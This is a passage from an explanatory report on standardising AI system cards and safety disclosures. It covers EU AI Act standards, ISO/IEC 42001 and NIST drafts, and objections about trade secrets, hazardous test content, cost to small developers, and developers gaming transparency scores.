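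- **CEN and CENELEC**, two European bodies, are writing standards for the EU AI Act. A company that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The work has run late, which was one of the reasons for postponing the rules on high-risk systems.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has procedures for managing AI, but it doesn't show that a particular refusal rate is correct. Sidhpurwala and colleagues see system cards and the ISO standard as complementary because the cards cover a system and the standard covers the organisation behind it. The NIST draft is the closest of the three to a schema for disclosures, and the 20 to 30 core fields would fit in it.

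Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues that shared documents won't be enough because the capacity to check AI systems is growing more slowly than the systems' abilities. He wants public, standardised testing tools. Taylor runs an AI company, Axiomatic AI, and may have a commercial interest in such tools. A common tool would still remove much of the manual work of disclosure by filling in the date, settings and sample size automatically.

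### Objections to a standard

Developers say that detailed disclosure would expose trade secrets. This is a strong argument for keeping training data and model designs private, but not for hiding the number of questions in a test. The standard requires a reason for each omission. A hash of the weights reveals nothing useful about them. Cryptographic proofs reveal a little more, and South and colleagues acknowledge that theirs show a model's general architecture.

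The danger of publishing some details is a better reason for secrecy. An enclave could let an auditor run a biological-weapons test without showing the developer the questions, while the developer keeps its weights private. Only the score and the hashes would become public. Outsiders could not judge the questions, so the regulator who approved them would need the expertise to do so.

The obvious worry for small developers is expense. The *Sketched Proposal* estimates 4 to 10 hours for a first card, 10 to 20 if the developer has to go back and add results for different groups of people, and about an hour per update. These figures are one person's guess and leave out the cost of the tests, which can be far higher. Mahajan and a co-author spent $6,000 on one set of biology tests. A small company could avoid most of the testing cost by entering "not tested", which is free and still gives customers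 some information. The legal duty to run expensive tests could stay with the largest developers, as it mostly does now.

A developer can also meet the standard in form only. It could name the same three unsafe uses on every card, or publish 64 random characters as the hash of a log that doesn't exist. Nobody would know the hash was fake until they asked for the file, so the standard would have to give an auditor the right to choose some hashes at random each year and demand the files behind them.

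Scores also tempt developers to raise them through wording alone. Mamirov and colleagues built a dashboard that shows a developer its transparency score and its weakest sections, so that it knows what to improve. A developer with a weak child-safety section might run a safety test, or it might just write two specific-sounding paragraphs, which the three language models that assign the scores could label "detailed". Checking individual fields, and whether the evidence behind them exists, would make writing to the score less rewarding.

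The last objection is that a standard would **lock in current methods while the field is still changing**. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Davies and Bearman respond by specifying what developers should disclose and leaving the choice of test open. This lets developers use the best available method and makes it harder to train a model for a known test, but it also makes results from different companies harder to compare.

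Developers could restore some continuity by running a few common tests for several years. The schema would need version numbers so software could still read a 2026 card after the fields changed in 2028.

Mamirov and colleagues advise against waiting for governments to agree on one global standard. Laws differ between countries, AI changes faster than governments negotiate, and the standard might contain only what the least willing government would accept. They also reject a new documentation framework, because developers already have several to choose from. These are reasons to add fields to existing system cards, starting with a few large developers that agree on which fields to add.
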